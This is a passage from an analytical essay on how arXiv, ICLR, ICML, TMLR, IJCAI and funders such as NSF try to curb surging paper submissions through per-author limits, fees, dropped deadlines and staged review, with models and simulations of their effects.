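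arXiv has provided the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. It announced its limit on the day the limit took effect, so authors could not rush their papers in beforehand. Submissions still rose by 4.4% from September to October, as Times Higher Education reported under a headline about the cap's failure to stop the increase.

Submissions to arXiv often rise in October, though. Price (2024), a librarian who follows scholarly publishing, reported a record for October 2024 too. arXiv received about 24,000 papers that month, roughly 17% more than in September. If submissions had risen by the same percentage in October 2026, arXiv would have received about 47,000 papers, 5,000 more than it did.

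The limit may account for part of that difference, but two pairs of months are very little evidence. A single conference deadline can change the month in which many preprints are posted. ICLR's deadline fell on October 1 in 2024 and on September 25 in 2026, so the earlier date may have shifted some preprints from October to September in 2026. The growth rate also varies a lot from month to month, especially now that AI agents can write papers.

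The October total may also exaggerate the limit's lasting effect. An author with four finished papers could post two in October and two in November, which would lower the October total without reducing the number of papers overall. Only authors who regularly produce more than two papers a month would build up a backlog that never clears, and such authors are rare. Even in mathematics, which had the largest jump in 2026, authors far outnumbered papers in September.

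The limit was also arXiv's fourth new restriction in about a year. Gault writes that the server stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025. In January 2026 it began requiring newcomers, who had previously needed only an academic email address, to get an endorsement from an established author. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated papers. Submissions in September were still about 55% higher than a year earlier, though the restrictions may have prevented a larger increase.

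TMLR's quota covers a whole year, so an author can use it all in the first few weeks, and its full effect may not appear until well into 2027. The editors announced further changes at the start of December without waiting to see that effect, which suggests they did not expect the quota to be enough.

The effect of the NIH limit is just as hard to judge. According to the agency, few researchers had averaged more than six applications a year, so the limit could directly remove only a small share of applications. The total number also depends on the agency's budget and on which grants it offers.

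None of these rules has a control group, and simply comparing venues with and without limits would be misleading because organisers tend to introduce a limit when they expect a surge. ICLR's chairs, for example, had heard from other venues that submissions without a qualified reviewer were increasing, and they expected many more in 2027. Venues with limits would therefore grow faster than others even if the limits worked moderately well.

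The evidence rules out a large effect on total submissions, unless more papers were held back at ICLR 2027 than reviewers received. Limits could still improve the mix of papers, even if total submissions doubled, for example by persuading prolific groups to send only their best work.

### Objections and the chairs' replies

ICLR's chairs concede that their limits will hurt some people, including established researchers from other fields who have not published at a listed venue, and junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that earlier conferences rejected after poor reviews. They say that they are not trying to screen people by academic credentials, and that the overload under the old rules would have hurt most submitters more than the limits will.

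The 2026 figures partly support them. About 60% of the papers without a reviewer had no author on another such paper, so the limit would not have affected most newcomers. One accepted paper at any listed venue also removes the restriction. But this exemption gives newcomers a reason to send more papers to the other listed venues, which shifts some of the overload there. One of those venues, TMLR, now has its own quota.

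Students in large groups face a different problem, because they don't choose how many papers their professor joins. If a professor appears on 25 submissions and nobody withdraws any, the chairs will reject five at random. A student whose only paper is among the 25 then has a one-in-five chance of losing it. The chairs say they set the limit at 20 instead of much lower because a stricter limit at short notice could have put junior authors at risk. Groups can also withdraw the extra papers between the abstract deadline and the paper deadline, although the professor will probably decide which ones to drop.

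ICML's rule can be harsher. If one paper breaks it, the chairs may reject every paper by any of that paper's authors, and group leaders are responsible even for abuse they didn't know about. A student could lose a sound paper because a colleague submitted a sliced or careless one under the same professor's name. Agarwal and colleagues urge group leaders to be vigilant. The threat probably makes professors read what they sign, which may be worth some unfairness, but the rejections hurt them much less than they hurt a student with one paper.

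A limit also gives people a reason to trade authorship. ICLR's chairs admit that qualified researchers now have an incentive to offer "gift authorships", putting their name on a newcomer's paper without contributing to it. The chairs are watching for such deals, ask people to report them, and trust senior researchers to refuse them.

The limit of 20 restrains any one person who wants to sell their name, but not the practice as a whole, because the people who reviewed for ICLR 2026 could together cover about 361,000 submissions at 20 papers each. It is harder for a professor to get around the limit by leaving their name off some papers, because a paper by students who have never published would then count towards the students' limit of one. Once the students have a paper at a listed venue, though, the group can divide its work among them and submit as much as before.

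arXiv's rule is easier still to get around. telescoper (2026), who blogs about astronomy, points out that it applies to the person who submits the paper and not to all its authors, so large collaborations can take turns submitting. A solo author has nobody to take turns with. This is a strange result, since the rise in solo papers by people using AI agents may include both the careless work that arXiv wants to stop and some of the most productive new research.

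The one-paper limit would probably exclude few good papers from conferences. Suppose it had removed 4% to 8% of submissions at ICLR 2026. If those papers were typical of the group without a reviewer, they would have included 90 to 180 of the conference's 5,355 accepted papers. The conference would also have needed 3% to 6% fewer reviews. Fewer good papers would be lost if authors submitted their best one, and the others could still go to another venue or appear as preprints.

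At arXiv, a limit mostly delays papers. Someone who finishes five papers in one month has to wait until the third month to post the last. That could matter in a race for priority, or to a researcher who wants to build on a colleague's result. The science writer Cutts (2026) nevertheless defends the cap in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, which begins with an app for pen pals that deliberately delivers letters slowly. Times Higher Education quotes "prolific" authors who say there are explanations for their output.

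Gooding (2026), writing on the blog of the security company Socket, also notes a debate over whether arXiv should limit everybody. Thomas Dietterich blames a small proportion of authors for much of the strain on moderators, which seems to favour restricting only those authors. arXiv used to do roughly that, at each moderator's discretion. A uniform rule spares moderators from judging individuals and treats famous and unknown authors alike, but it also restricts people whose papers were never a burden. The one-year bans already target offenders, so if arXiv can detect offenders reliably, it may not need a permanent uniform limit.

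One petition against ICLR's limit spread widely but was reportedly satire, so it is no guide to how many researchers object.

Limiting submissions per author also doesn't stop someone from submitting one paper they don't understand. Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of TMLR, invited authors to discuss ten submissions that were headed for desk rejection, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. This doesn't show how common the problem is, because the sample was small and included only papers the editors already meant to reject.

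TMLR will therefore interview some submitting authors from January 2027, before sending their papers to reviewers. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) explains that an automated system will ask the questions, because the editors could not conduct that many interviews themselves. The questions draw on research into educational testing, and the developers tried them out in an experiment with human subjects. The journal will also ask all authors to describe how each paper fits into their wider research plans, and will publish those descriptions once it reveals the authors' names. It will expect more ambitious projects than it did a year or two ago.

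## Calculations and simulations of submission limits

Most submission limits count each paper in full against every author's limit. A student who writes two papers alone therefore uses as much of their allowance as a professor who is one of ten authors on two others, even though the student's share of the reviewing load is two papers and the professor's is a fifth of one. Once a professor reaches the limit, students who are well below it also can't submit more papers with that professor.

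### Sharing the cost of a co-authored paper

*How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) considers how much a paper should count toward each author's limit, depending on its number of authors. Dividing each paper equally among its authors leaves a loophole. An author allowed two solo papers could join ten papers with five authors each, so someone could write ten papers alone and add four friends to each as authors.

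To find out how far the charge can fall before authors benefit from padding the author list, Shah needs a model of how authors share credit. Hodge and Greenberg proposed one in 1981, and Nils Hagen later checked it against surveys of how researchers in several fields perceive authorship. It uses the harmonic number H_a = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a, where a is the number of authors. The first author gets 1/H_a of the credit, the second gets half as much, the third gets a third as much as the first, and so on. With five authors, H_5 is 2.28, and the shares are 44%, 22%, 15%, 11% and 9%.

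Suppose a lead author has a budget of k, and a solo paper costs 1. Writing alone, this author can submit k papers and earn k units of credit. If the author adds names until each paper has a authors, and such a paper costs f(a), the budget covers k / f(a) papers. Each is worth 1/H_a to the lead author, so the total credit is

k / (f(a) × H_a)

This is no more than k only if f(a) is at least 1/H_a. Shah sets f(a) to 1/H_a, the lowest value that gives a lead author no reward for padding, and so the most generous to collaborators. Every paper then uses as much of its lead author's budget as it earns in credit. If f(a) were 1/a instead, adding four names to every paper would multiply the lead author's credit by 2.2. Shah also proves that when f(a) is 1/H_a, authors anywhere on the list can gain at most one extra paper's worth of credit by padding.

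Shah then adds a part of the price that never shrinks, because each listed author adds to the queue and benefits from the submission however many others sign it. Organisers choose the number of papers a solo author may submit, N1, and a ceiling that nobody can pass however many co-authors they have, N∞. Each author starts with a budget of N1, and a paper with a authors costs each of them

N1/N∞ + (1 − N1/N∞) / H_a

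If each author may submit two solo papers and at most 20 papers in total, a paper with a authors uses 0.1 + 0.9/H_a units of each author's allowance. A five-author paper uses 0.1 + 0.9/2.28, or about 0.49 units, per author, so someone who always works in groups of five can submit four papers. Two people who each write one paper and add the other's name use 2.8 units between them instead of 2, which discourages that trade.

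The ceiling of 20 has almost no effect in practice, because harmonic numbers grow so slowly. Even an author whose papers all had 100 names could submit only seven. Shah therefore offers a more general rule, in which organisers choose how many papers someone may submit in a collaboration of a realistic size. If the harmonic sum doesn't allow that many, the rule replaces each term 1/j with 1/j^p, using a p below 1 that gives the organisers' number. At p = 0, the rule is the same as dividing by the number of authors.

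TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* adopt this general rule. An author may submit two solo papers a year, or nine papers if each has nine authors. Reviewers and action editors, who handle submissions, get twice that budget. Desk-rejected papers also count against the budget, and every author on a paper must have enough budget left to submit it.

The sum of 1/i^p for i from 1 to 9 has to reach 9/2 = 4.5. At p = 1 the sum is H_9, which is only 2.83, so p has to fall to about 0.54. Shah states that the protection against padding holds only when p is 1. The table shows how much of that protection TMLR gives up, for an author with a budget of 2 whose papers all have the same number of authors. Each cell gives the number of whole papers the author may submit, then the credit a lead author would earn from them.

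| Authors per paper | Cost divided by authors | Harmonic price, ceiling of 20 | TMLR's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 papers, 2.0 credits | 2 papers, 2.0 credits | 2 papers, 2.0 credits |
| 2 | 4 papers, 2.7 credits | 2 papers, 1.3 credits | 3 papers, 2.0 credits |
| 3 | 6 papers, 3.3 credits | 3 papers, 1.6 credits | 4 papers, 2.2 credits |
| 5 | 10 papers, 4.4 credits | 4 papers, 1.8 credits | 6 papers, 2.6 credits |
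| 9 | 18 papers, 6.4 credits | 4 papers, 1.4 credits | 9 papers, 3.2 credits |

At TMLR, a lead author who adds eight names to every paper can earn 59% more credit than by writing alone. To prevent this, the journal would have had to allow no more than five papers with nine authors each.

The loophole is narrower than that figure makes it look, because each paper also uses some of the added authors' budgets. A nine-author paper uses 2 units of budget in total, as much as two solo papers. Nine people who signed everything the group wrote could submit nine papers a year in total, compared with eighteen if they each wrote alone. Padding the author list therefore works only with people who have budget to spare, which includes anyone who never meant to submit to the journal. Inventing such people is riskier, since the journal threatens lifetime bans for opening duplicate accounts.

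A bigger weakness is the credit model, because a committee that counts the papers on a CV gives full credit for each one. Reiter complained that many people believe they must reach a fixed number of papers. For them, the harmonic rule does reward padding author lists. In the example with a ceiling of 20, an author who adds four names to every paper can list four papers instead of two. Only a flat limit, which Shah set out to replace, removes that temptation.

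### Which papers to drop

When an author goes over a submission limit, the conference has to decide which papers to reject. In 2025, CVPR rejected any paper submitted after one of its authors had reached the limit of 25. ICLR chooses at random. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how these methods affect different authors. In its example, a professor submits 26 papers, the last of them with a student who has no other submissions. The professor loses one paper under either method. CVPR's method rejects the student's only paper, while random choice rejects it one time in 26.

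Rejecting papers by submission order also makes a busy professor's co-authors compete to submit early, which has nothing to do with the quality of their work.

Ideally, each author over the limit would lose exactly their excess papers, and no other author would lose any. Cao and colleagues prove that this is always possible with two authors but not with three or more. For example, suppose the limit is one paper, and Ana, Ben and Chloe have written three papers, one for each pair of them. Each has two papers and should keep one. If the conference keeps one paper, the author who didn't write it has none, and if it keeps two, the author who wrote both is over the limit.

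Cao and colleagues therefore look for the set of rejections that harms authors least. They measure the harm to an author as the share of that author's papers that the conference rejects, so losing an only paper counts as 1 and losing one of 26 counts as 0.04. Minimising the harm to the worst-off author is too hard to compute reliably for a large conference, so they minimise the average harm using linear programming, a fast standard method for finding the best allocation under a set of limits. In the example with the student, this rejects one of the professor's other 25 papers.

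Linear programming can keep a fraction of a paper, but they state that its best answer is always equivalent to the best answer in whole papers. The case of Ana, Ben and Chloe is a counterexample, because the method would keep half of each paper, one and a half in total, while a conference can keep only one. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) also allows fractions, for a different goal, but then rounds them to whole papers without putting anyone over the limit.

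A conference that enforces a submission limit by checking each author separately can reject more papers than it needs to. If two professors are each one paper over the limit and share a paper, rejecting the shared paper solves both problems, but separate checks may reject two. *Accept More, Reject Less* tests an algorithm designed to reject as few papers as possible on 11 years of ICLR submissions, applying limits that ICLR did not have at the time. The algorithm rejected up to 19.23% fewer papers than existing methods and ran in less than a minute. The largest improvement was for a limit of 22 papers at the 2024 meeting. A drop from 26 rejections to 21 would give that percentage, so the saving may be only five papers.

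Keeping the most papers can conflict with protecting students. If the paper that the two professors share is also a student's only submission, the algorithm that keeps the most papers would still reject it. Protecting the student means rejecting two other papers, one from each professor, so the other co-authors of those papers each lose a submission. In a large group, every one of the professor's papers may be some student's only submission, and then no algorithm can protect all the students.

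Cao and colleagues could test their method only on invented cases, because conferences don't publish data on desk rejections under a limit. Even so, organisers would lose nothing by using a method like theirs, and there seems to be no good argument for rejecting papers by order of submission.

### Limits in a simulated conference

None of these calculations can show whether a limit improves the papers a conference accepts. Arbuzov and colleagues simulate this by adding authors to the model of review noise they fitted to the NeurIPS experiments. The simulation has 30,000 authors who write about 20,000 papers per yearly cycle, and a few of them write far more than the rest. A paper's quality depends partly on its lead author's ability. Each paper has 2.5 co-authors on average, and prolific authors are more likely to be among them. The number of authors grows by 40% a cycle, and newcomers are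 as able as everyone else.

The simulated conference accepts 24.5% of all papers written, even when a limit reduces the number submitted. Arbuzov and colleagues did not simulate ICLR's limit of 20 papers per author, because it affects so few people. They compared ICLR's rule for newcomers with two stricter rules of their own and ran the simulation for three cycles. The table gives results for the third cycle, with a correlation of 0.5 between an author's ability and a paper's quality.

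| Limit | Papers blocked | Reviewing hours saved | Top 3% of papers: share accepted | Share of blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 91% | |
| ICLR 2027: at most one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors | 3.6% | about 4% | 89% | 76% |
| Every paper needs an author with a past acceptance | 10% | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Lead authors submit only the two papers they rate highest | 24% | 24% | 89% | 29% |

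The 3.6% figure is near the low end of the range that ICLR's own 2026 numbers imply. If it is about right, the newcomer rule can have had very little effect on the size of the 2027 meeting.

Arbuzov and colleagues also conclude that rules based on past acceptance don't select better papers. In their simulation, the blocked papers are as good as the papers that are allowed. Authors with a past acceptance are only about a tenth of a standard deviation more able than those without one, because noisy reviews decided who got accepted. This result also depends on assuming that newcomers are as able as everyone else and that prolific co-authors can be of any ability.

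The simulation probably overstates how many excellent papers the 2027 rule keeps out. At ICLR 2026, reviewers accepted about 16% of the papers that had no author on the reviewing committee, a group similar but not identical to the one the rule limits, and 31% of the rest. If reviews are as noisy as the simulation assumes, a gap of that size means the first group's papers were about two-thirds of a standard deviation worse on average and only about a fifth as likely to belong to the top 3%. The rule burdens newcomers under any assumption, because it exempts anyone who has already published.

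Arbuzov and colleagues stress that under a limit of two papers, authors drop about 6% of the top-3% papers before anyone reads them. But a conference with no limit already rejects 9% of these papers. With the limit, it accepts the same number of papers from a smaller pool, so a top paper that is submitted is more likely to get in. The share of all top-3% papers accepted therefore falls only from 91% to 89%. With 20,000 papers, the limit loses about a dozen top papers and saves nearly 30,000 hours of reviewing, which seems worthwhile.

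The trade-off is worse if a paper's quality depends more on its author's ability. When the correlation between ability and quality is 0.7, the limit cuts the accepted share of top papers from 93% to 84%, or by about 54 papers, because the most able authors write several of the best papers each. Arbuzov and colleagues say that changing this correlation, whose true value is unknown, alters none of their conclusions, but raising it to 0.7 more than quadruples the number of top papers lost to the limit.

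The result also depends on authors knowing which of their papers are best. In the simulation, authors rate their own papers considerably more accurately than reviewers do. Shah cites an ICML 2023 experiment, in which authors ranked their own submissions, as evidence that authors can choose well among their papers. But Shah also cites a study in which co-authors often disagreed about which of their joint papers was better. The simulated limit also counts only the papers that someone leads. A limit of two that counted every authorship, as real limits do, would be far harsher on professors with large groups.

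### If authors changed what they write

In the simulation, authors write the same papers whatever the limit is. For example, an author limited to two submissions still writes five papers and discards three. People who defend limits hope that authors will instead start fewer projects and spend longer on each. The simulation cannot test this because it fixes each paper's quality in advance.

A small improvement in paper quality would offset the loss of top papers under a limit of two. Paper quality in the simulation follows a normal distribution, so the number of papers above a high, fixed bar rises quickly with average quality. If authors improved each paper they still submitted by 0.03 standard deviations, the number above the top-3% bar would rise by about 7%, more than replacing the 6% that the limit removes. With a correlation of 0.7 between ability and quality, the improvement needed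 to break even is 0.05 standard deviations. Nobody has measured what authors do with the time they save, but a researcher who drops one paper in four should be able to improve the rest by that much.

Authors could also respond in worse ways. They could run many quick studies and submit the most striking, as Higginson and Munafò's model suggests, or trade authorship. They could send their other papers to a different conference. The simulation includes only one conference and no resubmission, so it doesn't count the hours that blocked papers would take up elsewhere. Across the whole field, a limit at a single conference would save less than the table suggests.

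### Full reviews only for finalists

Arbuzov and colleagues would rather keep submissions open and change how conferences review them. In their alternative, a conference with 1,000 submissions would work like this:

1. An AI system checks every paper for clarity and basic errors of reasoning, without judging the idea, and turns back 200. A conference can skip this step.
2. AI drafts a short summary of each remaining paper. Every summary has the same four parts, which cover the question the paper addresses, its main idea, what it claims to have found and what supports that claim. The authors fix any mistakes and sign off on the text.
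3. Each submission names one of its authors as a reader, with no requirement to have published before. Readers get random sets of ten summaries and put each set in order from best to worst. Twenty readers place each paper, and the 300 with the best average places become finalists.
4. Three readers review each finalist in full and check whether the paper delivers what its summary claims. The conference combines these reviews with the earlier rankings and accepts 245.

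If ordering ten summaries takes an hour and a full review takes two, the rankings take 1,600 hours and the full reviews 1,800, for a total of 3,400. Three full reviews of every paper would take 6,000. At the size of NeurIPS 2026, the system would need 104,000 hours instead of 184,000.

In the simulation it also selects papers much better. Papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10% are accepted 95.5% of the time, up from 74%. Decision reproducibility rises from 51% to 73%. A paper in the top 0.5% becomes a spotlight or oral presentation 97% of the time, up from 37%. Chairs could get about half of that last gain without a new system, since picking by average review score raises the rate to 66%.

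Most of this depends on how accurately people can judge a paper from its summary, which has not been measured. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a person who spends six minutes on a summary judges the paper as accurately as a reviewer who spends two hours on all of it. When they test this assumption by making the rankings three times as noisy, the system still accepts 85.8% of the papers between the top 3% and the top 10%. If judgments of both full papers and summaries were noisier, the advantage would disappear at about six times the noise.

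These tests treat the extra errors as independent, so averaging twenty readers' judgments largely cancels them out. But twenty people who read the same misleading summary will make the same mistake. By the formula for noisy reviews, the average of twenty independent judgments correlates with quality at 0.94, compared with 0.74 for today's three full reviews. If a summary's mistakes and omissions add an error that all its readers share, the twenty judgments are no better than the three reviews once the variance of that error reaches about 70% of the variance in paper quality. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a shared error, under which the system accepted 81.5% of the same papers. But they sized it to match the disagreement in today's reviews, so it doesn't cover flaws that only the summaries introduce.

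The simulation also treats whatever readers agree on as quality. One variant tests the effect of a shared bias by giving everyone who reads a full paper the same preference for polished presentation, with half the variance of quality. With this bias, the present system repeated its own decisions more often (56% instead of 50%) and accepted fewer of the good papers between the top 3% and the top 10% (66% instead of 75%). The staged system was barely affected, but only because the simulation assumes that a fixed form removes the polish. Authors who approve the summary have a strong incentive to put some back.

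A shared distaste for unfamiliar ideas would matter more to progress, because crowded fields may already neglect such ideas, as Chu and Evans worry. An unusual paper is hard to explain in four short parts, and readers with six minutes may well rank it near the bottom. The simulation doesn't test for this, because no paper in it divides its readers. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings might favour work that is easy to summarise and hard to dispute.

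Several organisations have tried parts of the system. At ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, applicants for telescope time rank one another's proposals in sets of ten, and their rankings vary about as much as those of expert panels did before discussion. But those proposals are short, and the applicants read them in full. The US National Science Foundation introduced four-page preliminary proposals in two of its biology divisions in 2012, and about three-quarters did not advance to the full-proposal stage. Reviewers' workload fell by 26% in one division and 18% in the other, but it also fell by 24% in comparison programmes, so it's not clear that the preliminary stage saved reviewers any work.

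The most relevant trial, at the 2021 AAAI conference, was simpler. Each of 7,133 papers first got two full reviews. The organisers rejected the 2,615 papers (37%) for which both reviewers confidently recommended rejection, and sent the rest to more reviewers. They estimated that only 2.9% of the rejected papers would have been accepted after the full process. If NeurIPS 2026 had stopped at two reviews instead of three for the same share of its papers, it would have saved about 23,000 hours, or 12%. That is three times what ICLR's newcomer rule saved in the simulation, and it doesn't prevent anyone from submitting or depend on summaries or AI.

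Authors would get less feedback under either scheme. At AAAI, authors rejected early got two reviews and no chance to reply. In the system Arbuzov and colleagues propose, 700 of every 1,000 papers would get no written review, only an AI report and, if they reached the ranking stage, their average place among ten. Many of their authors would submit the same paper to the next conference without knowing what a reviewer would have told them to fix.

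## Fees, open deadlines, waiting periods and reviewing duties

At most machine-learning conferences, authors lose almost nothing when a paper is rejected, which helps explain why so many rejected papers are resubmitted. Organisers can discourage submissions without capping their number by charging fees, imposing a waiting period after rejection, or asking authors to review in return. Some funders and venues have instead dropped the deadlines that push people to submit work before it is ready.

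### Submission fees

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) began charging for submissions in 2026, when it met jointly with the European conference ECAI. Under IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), a submission is free if none of its authors appears on any other submission to the meeting, and costs $100 otherwise. If a professor submits one paper with each of five students, the group owes $500, even though each student has only one paper. Authors have a week after the deadline to pay, and abstracts that never become full papers are free. The fees fund registration discounts for reviewers.

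IJCAI's 2026 meeting, held jointly with ECAI, received 6,342 full submissions, including demonstrations, according to the German research centre DFKI (2026). A conference directory, MyHuiban's *IJCAI 2026*, lists 5,404 for 2025 and 5,651 for 2024. Submissions therefore grew by 17% in 2026, while NeurIPS grew by 42% and AAAI roughly doubled. But IJCAI's submissions were already shrinking slightly before the fee, so something else was holding them down, perhaps its limit of eight papers per author. The 2026 total may also cover more tracks than the earlier ones, and the joint meeting probably drew authors who would otherwise have gone to ECAI. These totals can't show whether the fee had any effect. It would help to know how many papers authors paid the fee for, and how many registered abstracts they then dropped.

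Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Honest signaling in academic publishing*, explain how a fee could improve the mix of submissions as well as reduce their number. In their model, a scientist has good papers and weak ones, knows which is which, and can send each to a high-ranking or a low-ranking journal. The low-ranking journal accepts everything. The high-ranking journal accepts good papers more often but sometimes accepts weak ones by mistake. If submitting is free, the scientist sends every paper to the high-ranking journal first, because the scientist loses nothing if it is rejected.

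Now suppose it costs C to try the high-ranking journal. Call the value of publishing there B and the value of publishing in the other one b, and let P_h and P_l be the chances that the high-ranking journal accepts a good paper and a weak one. The scientist sends it only the good papers when

P_l × (B − b) < C < P_h × (B − b)

If publishing in the better journal is worth $5,000 more to an author, and the journal accepts half of good papers and a tenth of weak ones, any submission fee between $500 and $2,500 makes submitting worthwhile only for good papers. A lower fee makes weak papers worth submitting too, and a higher one deters everyone. The range narrows as reviewing gets noisier, and no fee works if reviewers can't tell good papers from weak ones. Tiokhin and colleagues suggest that slow reviews and fussy formatting rules may also do some good by making hopeless submissions less attractive.

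IJCAI's $100 fee is probably too low to work this way. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one committee accepted about 15% of the papers that the other had rejected. At that rate, paying $100 to submit a typical rejected paper is worthwhile if acceptance is worth more than about $670, which it usually is in a field where hiring depends on papers. Authors also overestimate their chances. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, cites a survey at a major computer-science conference in which the median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, while the actual rate was about 25%. Someone who expects 70% will pay $100 if they value acceptance at more than about $143.

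Many economics journals charge similar sums. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, checked 500 economics journals in July 2026 and found that 113 charge for submissions, with a median fee of $143. Among the 50 highest-ranked journals, 68% charge a fee, compared with 2% of the 50 lowest-ranked. Of the 32 fees that Fourie could compare with 2019, 23 had gone up. These figures don't show how many papers the fees keep away, because fees may reduce submissions, but journals may also introduce them because they already receive too many.

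Economists face delays as well as fees, because they may send a paper to only one journal at a time and can wait months for an answer. In Fourie's model the wait deters submissions, as a fee does, so a slow journal can limit its queue with a smaller fee than a fast one needs. By that reasoning, machine-learning conferences, which usually decide within a few months, would need higher fees than most economics journals. A fee at one venue doesn't help reviewers elsewhere if the author sends the paper to the next venue. The field's total reviewing load falls only if some authors give up, try fewer venues or choose venues that use fewer reviews per paper.

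### Whether fees shut out poorer authors

*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* recommends trying fees but notes that even a nominal one may keep out researchers with little funding. Lawford's model compares a fee with a per-author quota that gives reviewers the same number of papers. Unlike the quota, the fee lets an author who has had an exceptional year submit more. But because $100 means more to some people than to others, well-funded authors submit their mediocre papers while poorer ones hold back good ones.

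AI makes papers easier to write, which makes the drawback worse. Suppose every author has eight papers ready, the conference can review an average of two per author, and half the authors are twice as sensitive to a fee as the other half. In Lawford's model, a fee high enough to bring submissions down to that level excludes the more sensitive half entirely, and the rest submit four papers each. Under a quota, everyone submits their best two. If the papers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, submitted papers average 0.83 under the quota and 0.75 under the fee. The example assumes that the two groups write equally good papers and that authors can rank their own work, which they seem to do better than they can predict its chances of acceptance.

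Waivers are the usual way to help authors who can't afford a fee. Of the journals in Fourie's census, 88 report a waiver for authors in low-income countries and 18 have a student rate. But those categories miss a poorly funded group in a rich country, and waivers bring back some of the submissions the fee was meant to stop. Collecting the fee later helps authors who lack the money when they submit, but refunding it after the decision doesn't. Charging only for accepted papers is easier still on these authors, but it does little to deter weak papers, whose authors will probably never have to pay.

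IJCAI's fee exemption depends on how many papers the authors have, not on how much money they have. It protects an independent student with one paper, but a group with two papers that share an author pays the same whether it is at a rich company or a poor university. The fee is small compared with the cost of the trip to Bremen that IJCAI required of authors whose papers it accepted, though authors of rejected papers pay the fee too. At an acceptance rate of 13.5%, a group that pays for every paper spends about $740 in fees per acceptance, which a company laboratory would hardly notice. A flat fee high enough to make the company hesitate would exclude many universities, so a fair and effective fee would probably have to rise steeply with the number of papers.

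Quotas alone may not be enough either. Lawford reports that the journal *California Management Review* added a fee in September 2026 because its submission caps had not worked well enough.

### What happened when a funder dropped its deadlines

In April 2015 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) dropped the twice-yearly deadlines for four earth science grant programmes and began accepting applications at any time. Applications fell from 804 in 2014 to 327 in the first 11 months after the change, according to a report quoted in OSP Fordham's *Experiment shows eliminating deadlines dramatically reduces submissions* (2016). The official in charge saw no change in applicants' ages or in the kinds of university they came from.

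The usually cited drop of 59% compares those two numbers directly. Scaling the 11-month number up to 12 months makes the drop 56%. NSF's *Removal of deadlines for program solicitations within the Surface Earth Processes Section* also announced the change before a last round of deadlines in January 2015. Anyone with a proposal ready could have submitted it then, and neither number includes that round, so part of the drop may have been due to timing.

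Fesler and Fox (2022), in *No-Deadlines Synthetic Control and Exploratory Outcomes Analysis*, ran a better test on two other programmes, in Antarctic and Arctic research. They compared each with a weighted mix of NSF geoscience programmes that had kept their deadlines, choosing weights that made the mix closely match the programme's own figures in the years before the change. The mix's later figures estimate what would have happened had the programme kept its deadlines. A simple before-and-after comparison might not separate the effect of removing deadlines from the effects of other events, such as the five-week government shutdown that stopped NSF's review panels in fiscal year 2019.

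The two programmes received 123 to 128 fewer proposals than this method predicted. The share that reviewers rated "fair" was 4 to 9 percentage points lower, and the average request was more than $250,000 larger. The share rated exceptional did not change consistently. So the average proposal got a little better, mainly because there were fewer weak ones. But if the share of exceptional proposals stayed about the same while the total fell, NSF must have received fewer exceptional ones too. Some of those ideas may have gone to other funders or never been written up. Blattman, in *How can the National Science Foundation cope with an exploding number*, thought first of procrastinators, who would lose out without a deadline even if their ideas were good.

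Fesler and Fox call their results exploratory. They chose these two programmes from twelve because the comparison mix fitted them well before the change. They had only six or seven programmes from which to build each mix, and they ran no significance tests. Their method worked poorly for NSF's biology programmes. The University of Houston notes that demand there fell by 50% over a decade while the success rate doubled from 18% to 36%, and discusses the removal of deadlines as one possible cause. But NSF also stopped requiring preliminary proposals in some core biology programmes when it dropped the deadlines, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in demand came from removing the deadlines.

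Even with these caveats, the earth-science and polar programmes are the best evidence that changing the rules can reduce submissions without forbidding any. The drops were large, and there was no such drop in programmes that were similar to the polar ones but had deadlines.

### Rolling review in machine learning

TMLR has no deadlines, and it has judged papers mainly on whether their evidence supports their claims. Its submissions tripled in a year, whereas the NSF's dropped. Lawford quotes the editors' complaint that many people sent "four to six papers within one or two weeks".

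The difference may arise because researchers write grant proposals only to submit them, so without a date to aim for they may never start. Machine-learning researchers already write for the deadlines of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and they can submit a paper to TMLR the day after any of them rejects it. Dropping the deadline at one venue may therefore mostly make it a convenient place to send papers rejected elsewhere. To test whether the NSF result applies to machine learning, one of the large conferences would have to drop its deadline, or several would have to do so together. TMLR's growth can't answer this, because nobody knows how many papers the journal would have received with a yearly deadline.

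ACL Rolling Review still has deadlines, which have come every ten weeks since May 2025. An author who isn't ready can wait ten weeks instead of a year, which ought to make rushing less tempting. But frequent cycles also make rejection less of a setback. Similarly, in Fourie's model of journals, faster decisions save authors some waiting but also send rejected papers back into the system sooner.

The May 2026 cycle still drew 17,087 submissions, far more than the January cycle. This isn't a clean test of the design either, because authors choose a cycle according to the conference it feeds, and in 2025 the May cycle fed EMNLP, one of the largest conferences in language processing. Frequent deadlines weren't enough to stop the growth, but it is unclear from the totals whether they slowed it or added to it.

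### Waiting periods and reviews that follow a paper

Some funders have limited applications from people whose earlier proposals were rejected. In 2009 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British funder, stopped accepting resubmissions it had not invited and restricted repeatedly unsuccessful applicants to one application over the next 12 months. The rules applied to all applicants at once, so there was no comparison group, and any later fall in applications could have had other causes. More recently, the head of the European Research Council called for "painful measures" to limit resubmissions, according to an April 2026 news report cited by Shah.

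The model by Tiokhin and colleagues suggests why a cost on rejected papers may work better than a fee. Everyone pays a fee, but a cost that follows rejection falls mostly on weak papers, because reviewers reject those more often. Call that cost c. If submitting is free, authors try the better journal only when their chance of acceptance is above

c / (B − b + c)

If the better journal is again worth $5,000 more and a rejection costs the author the equivalent of $2,500, the threshold is 2,500 / 7,500, or one in three.

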